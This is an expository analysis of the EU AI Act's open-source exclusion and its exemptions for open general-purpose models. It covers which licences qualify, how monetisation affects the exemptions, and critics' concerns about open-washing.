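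The wording favours the first reading, since Article 2(12) names all three kinds of system in the same "unless" clause. The narrow reading also creates a practical problem, because Article 50 contains no fines or powers of investigation, so authorities would have to rely on other parts of the Act to enforce it against an open-source chatbot. The European Commission does not settle the point. Its section on open source mentions only the transparency duties, but elsewhere it says the literacy duty applies to providers and deployers of Article 50 systems, with no exception for open source.

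For most chatbots, the difference is whether that literacy duty applies. The difference could matter more for a chatbot with an Annex III purpose that its provider considers not to be high-risk, such as one that only collects missing documents from job applicants. The provider has to document its assessment and register the chatbot if the whole Act applies, but not under the narrow reading.

### Is the exclusion nearly empty?

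Orrick concludes that the exclusion "ultimately has little practical effect", because the systems in its three exceptions carry most of the Act's obligations. This accurately describes the duties. A spam filter's developer would owe almost nothing even without the exclusion, and the 2026 weakening of the literacy duty reduced that further. But Orrick concedes that an organisation may have a lighter burden if it develops or uses open-source systems that nobody monetises.

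Wernick and Meding make a related complaint on behalf of researchers. Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, but the Act's research exclusion covers only systems developed and put into service solely for science, and does not cover placing them on the market. An open licence does not exempt these systems if they are high-risk. Wernick and Meding think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement, but they still expect cautious legal departments to discourage publication.

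Their argument is strongest for a complete high-risk system, such as a working demonstration of an exam-scoring tool. The argument also depends on their broad reading of "commercial activity", unless the researcher gives the system directly to a user. Much research produces only a model, and they themselves suggest that researchers could publish the model alone to avoid the high-risk rules.

One reply to both criticisms is that the Act regulates risk, not licences. A biased hiring tool harms a rejected applicant just as much if its code is public, and even GitHub asked for the high-risk exception. This defends the exceptions well, but it doesn't show that the rest of the exclusion is worth much.

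The better argument for the exclusion is that it gives developers certainty. The developer of an open-source transcription tool does not have to work out whether donations make her project commercial, whether she counts as a provider, or what literacy measures she must take for her helpers. She only has to check that the tool is outside the three exceptions. That check is easy for transcription and harder for a writing assistant. An assistant that only corrects grammar stays outside Article 50, but it loses the exclusion if its developer adds a button that rewrites whole paragraphs and supplies the assistant commercially.

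## How does it differ from the exemption for general-purpose AI models?

Article 2(12) exempts the AI systems it covers from the whole Act. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) separately exempt providers of open general-purpose AI models from three duties. Article 25(4) contains another exemption, for people who publish tools and components that other companies build into high-risk systems.

| Provision | What it covers | Conditions | What it lifts | What remains |
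|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems | Free and open-source licence; not supplied as high-risk or under Article 5 or 50 | The whole Act | Nothing under the Act |
| Article 53(2) | General-purpose AI models | Licence allowing access, use, modification and distribution; public parameters, architecture and usage information; no systemic risk | Two documentation duties | Copyright policy, training-data summary, cooperation with authorities |
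| Article 54(6) | The same models, if the provider is outside the EU | As for Article 53(2) | Appointing a representative in the EU | As for Article 53(2) |
| Article 25(4) | Tools, services, processes and components for high-risk systems, but not general-purpose models | Public release under a free and open-source licence | A written agreement to help the system's provider comply | The system's provider keeps all its own duties |

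Under Article 25(4), a volunteer who maintains an open-source library for cleaning data does not have to sign an agreement with every company that uses it in a hiring tool. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page only encourages maintainers to publish model cards and data sheets, which are standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

### The duties on general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

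- keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation, and show it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model documentation about its capabilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

An open release exempts the provider from the two documentation duties but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this on the grounds that publishing a model's parameters and architecture already makes it fairly transparent, but reveals little about the training data or how the provider dealt with copyright.

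Many open models have no such duties in the first place, because they are not general-purpose. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that much computation.

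The most powerful models get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this threshold. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whatever its licence.

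### A language model with a chat interface

Suppose a company in Canada trains a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP. To attract customers for its consulting business, it publishes the model in an open repository under Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, together with a chat interface.

With the interface, the release is an AI system that talks to people and generates text, so it falls under Article 50 and loses the exclusion. Under Recital 97, which the Commission quotes, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and supplies that system has the duties for models as well as those for systems. But the company has published the parameters, the architecture and instructions for use, so it qualifies for the model exemption. It needs no EU representative and does not have to prepare either set of documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

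The duties for the model should remain even if the company replaces the chat window with an invoice sorter that qualifies for the exclusion. Otherwise a provider could avoid its duties on copyright and training-data summaries by packaging its model with a trivial program.

The duties can also fall on different companies. If a second firm writes the chat interface and supplies it commercially, that firm has the Article 50 duties and the Canadian company has only the duties for the model. If the second firm also retrains the model, the Commission would normally regard it as the provider of a new model only if the retraining used more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and its duties would then cover only the modification.

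The exemptions are hard to reconcile if someone builds a hiring tool on the Canadian model. Article 53(2) exempts the company from giving documentation to the tool's maker, but the exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25(4) might still require the company to agree in writing to help the maker comply. It is hard to see how this would work when the maker is a stranger who has downloaded the model, and a court might decide that Article 25(4) does not apply to models supplied by public download.

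### Two articles out of 113?

Kazeeva concludes that the Act's open-source relief is very limited because it concerns only "two (out of 113) articles", meaning Articles 53 and 54. She starts from Article 2(12), treats systemic-risk models as a further exception to it, and then looks for the remaining relief in the chapter on general-purpose models.

Kazeeva merges two separate provisions. Article 2(12) does not cover models as such, so Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cannot be limits on it. If it did cover them, Article 53(2) would be pointless, since a model outside the Act would not need relief from two of its duties. Kazeeva's count also leaves out the open-source spam filter, to which none of the 113 articles applies. Osborne lists the provisions separately, which fits the text better.

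Her count is right for someone who publishes only a general-purpose model, and nearly right for the Canadian company, whose chat interface cannot use the exclusion.

Kazeeva also argues that the documentation relief is worth little, because a provider must publish most of the same information to qualify for it. This is largely true of the documentation for companies that build on the model, since the Commission requires the public usage information to cover the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it. But the documentation for authorities must also describe the training methods, the origin of the data, the computation used and the energy consumed, and Article 53(2) does not require providers to publish any of this. The exemption therefore saves the most work for a provider who releases the parameters and keeps the training process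 secret.

Kazeeva sees providers outside the EU as the real beneficiaries, because only they gain from Article 54(6). EU companies never needed a representative, so the exemption does not directly disadvantage them, but it does make enforcement harder. A representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. Without one, the AI Office has to pursue a foreign provider directly.

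### Which licences count

Article 53(2) specifies what the licence must allow and what the provider must publish. Article 2(12) refers only to "free and open-source licences". In its 2026 guidelines on Article 50, the Commission explains this phrase in a footnote that quotes recital 102. The footnote does not mention the more detailed tests the Commission published a year earlier for general-purpose models.

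Under those tests, a licence fails if any of the four rights in Article 53(2) is missing. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify it:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that begin once a product has a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

A licence may let people publish their modified versions under closed licences, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* points out. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says the permissive software licences Apache 2.0 and MIT should qualify. It classes the language model OLMo 2 as exempt and Meta's Llama 3-8B as not exempt.

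The Commission is less clear about licences that forbid harmful uses. It says a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from those on credit and sharing terms, but a few paragraphs later it accepts safety-oriented restrictions if they are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory, and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using a model to design weapons would probably be acceptable, but a long list of forbidden uses that includes merely embarrassing ones probably would not.

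The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. As Kazeeva describes it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

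People who see data as part of an AI system's source have criticised the definition for not requiring the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative replied that copyright and privacy law often prevent developers from sharing it, and that a stricter rule would exclude open-source AI from fields such as healthcare. The Act requires neither the training code nor this level of detail about the data as a condition of openness. The Commission also tolerates safety restrictions, which conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so some licences that fail the definition could pass under the Act.

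### Do the model guidelines apply to Article 2(12)?

The Commission's 2025 guidelines were written only for providers of general-purpose AI models. Their licence tests probably also apply to Article 2(12), because Article 2(12) and the model exemption both use the phrase "free and open-source licence", and the tests come from recital 102, which refers to software and data in general. If so, a spam filter released under a research-only licence would not qualify for the exclusion.

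A licence that forbids modification would not be open-source in any ordinary sense. A developer could object that Article 53(2) adds the words "that allows for the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model", which would be unnecessary if every free and open-source licence had to allow these things. But legislators often repeat themselves for clarity.

Article 53(2) requires developers to publish parameters, architecture and usage information in addition to meeting the licence condition, while Article 2(12) contains no similar requirement. Even so, a right to study and change software is of little use without the source code, so a developer who publishes only a compiled program under an MIT licence would have a weak claim to the exclusion.

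Many programs are only partly open. For example, an open-source email sorter might send each message to a company's closed model and display the answer. The developer's own code is published, but the public cannot inspect or change the model that does the sorting. The Act does not specify how much of a system must be open. Since Article 2(12) refers to the system, and the model is an essential component of it, it is safer to assume that such a program does not qualify for the exclusion.

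### Charging money

According to recital 103, AI components provided for a price or otherwise monetised should not benefit from the exceptions for free and open-source components. Monetising includes selling technical support or other related services, and using personal data for any purpose beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten staff, do not count.

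This conflicts with ordinary open-source practice. Kazeeva points out that the Free Software Foundation uses "free" to mean freedom, not price, and that the Open Source Initiative permits the sale of open-source software. Companies such as Red Hat have built large businesses by selling support for software that anyone may copy. The recital may reflect the idea that a developer who earns money from a product can afford to comply with the law. If so, it is a crude test, since a small firm that depends on support contracts could lose the exemption while a large technology company that gives its model away keeps it.

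In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission reads the recital more leniently. Paid support, extensions and even premium versions are acceptable if they are optional and the model itself remains free. Providers lose the exemption if users have to buy support to get access, if academics use the model for free but businesses must pay, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website and users there must pay or see advertisements. The Canadian company could therefore sell consulting and still keep the model exemption. This reading is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with the recital's plain reference to technical support, and the Court of Justice might not accept it.

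It is doubtful that the rule applies to Article 2(12). The recital concerns "AI components", whereas Article 2(12) covers systems and contains no condition about price. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the wording of an article. But it would be strange if a developer could sell a complete system and keep the exclusion, yet lose an exemption by selling one of its parts. A firm that charges for an open-source spam filter therefore has a good textual argument for the exclusion but cannot be sure that it applies. The firm also has less at stake than a model provider, which without its exemption would have to prepare two sets of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative.

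Two other EU laws use a simpler test for open-source software, based on whether the activity is commercial. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act is similar. Its recital 18, quoted in the guide for model developers, states that supplying open-source software should not count as commercial if the manufacturer does not monetise it. Under both laws, monetisation helps determine whether the activity is commercial, and therefore whether the law applies. The AI Act treats commercial activity and the model exemption separately, so a free release may be commercial enough to place a model on the market and still qualify for the exemption.

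### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming to be open while withholding important parts of a system. Kazeeva fears that the Act's vague wording will encourage "openish" models and that these will give users a false sense of security. She takes the term "openish" from a 2024 article by the lawyer Kate Downing.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, treat open-washing as a form of "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They argue that the exemptions give developers lighter rules in return for contributing something useful to the public. A company could break this bargain by withholding documentation, using a restrictive licence or putting the model behind a sign-up form. It could also publish a model that needs hardware few others can afford, or leave out the safety filters and watermarking tools that make a model usable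 in the EU. They add that large firms may give models away to make rivals' products worthless.

These are mostly predictions, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little evidence yet of how companies were responding to the Act. Their paper appeared a month before the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which address several of the tactics. Under the guidelines, research-only licences and user thresholds disqualify a model from the exemption. Sign-up forms are acceptable only as a reasonable security measure, and demanding personal data for other reasons counts as monetising the model. The usage information must include certain minimum content, so a provider cannot publish only the parameters and leave others to work out how to run the model.

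The guidelines do not require providers to release the training code or data, and they set no conditions on whether others can afford to run the model, whether it comes with safety tools, or why a company gives it away. The Act partly addresses the missing data, because every provider of an open general-purpose model must still publish a training summary. Outsiders can learn from the summary roughly what went into a model, but they cannot use it to rebuild the model.

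The charge of open-washing is weaker against Article 2(12). The exclusion lifts so few duties in practice that companies have little reason to abuse it, although Yew and colleagues call it a "total exemption". Providers of general-purpose models have a much stronger incentive, because their exemption lets them avoid documenting their training process for the authorities without making that process public.
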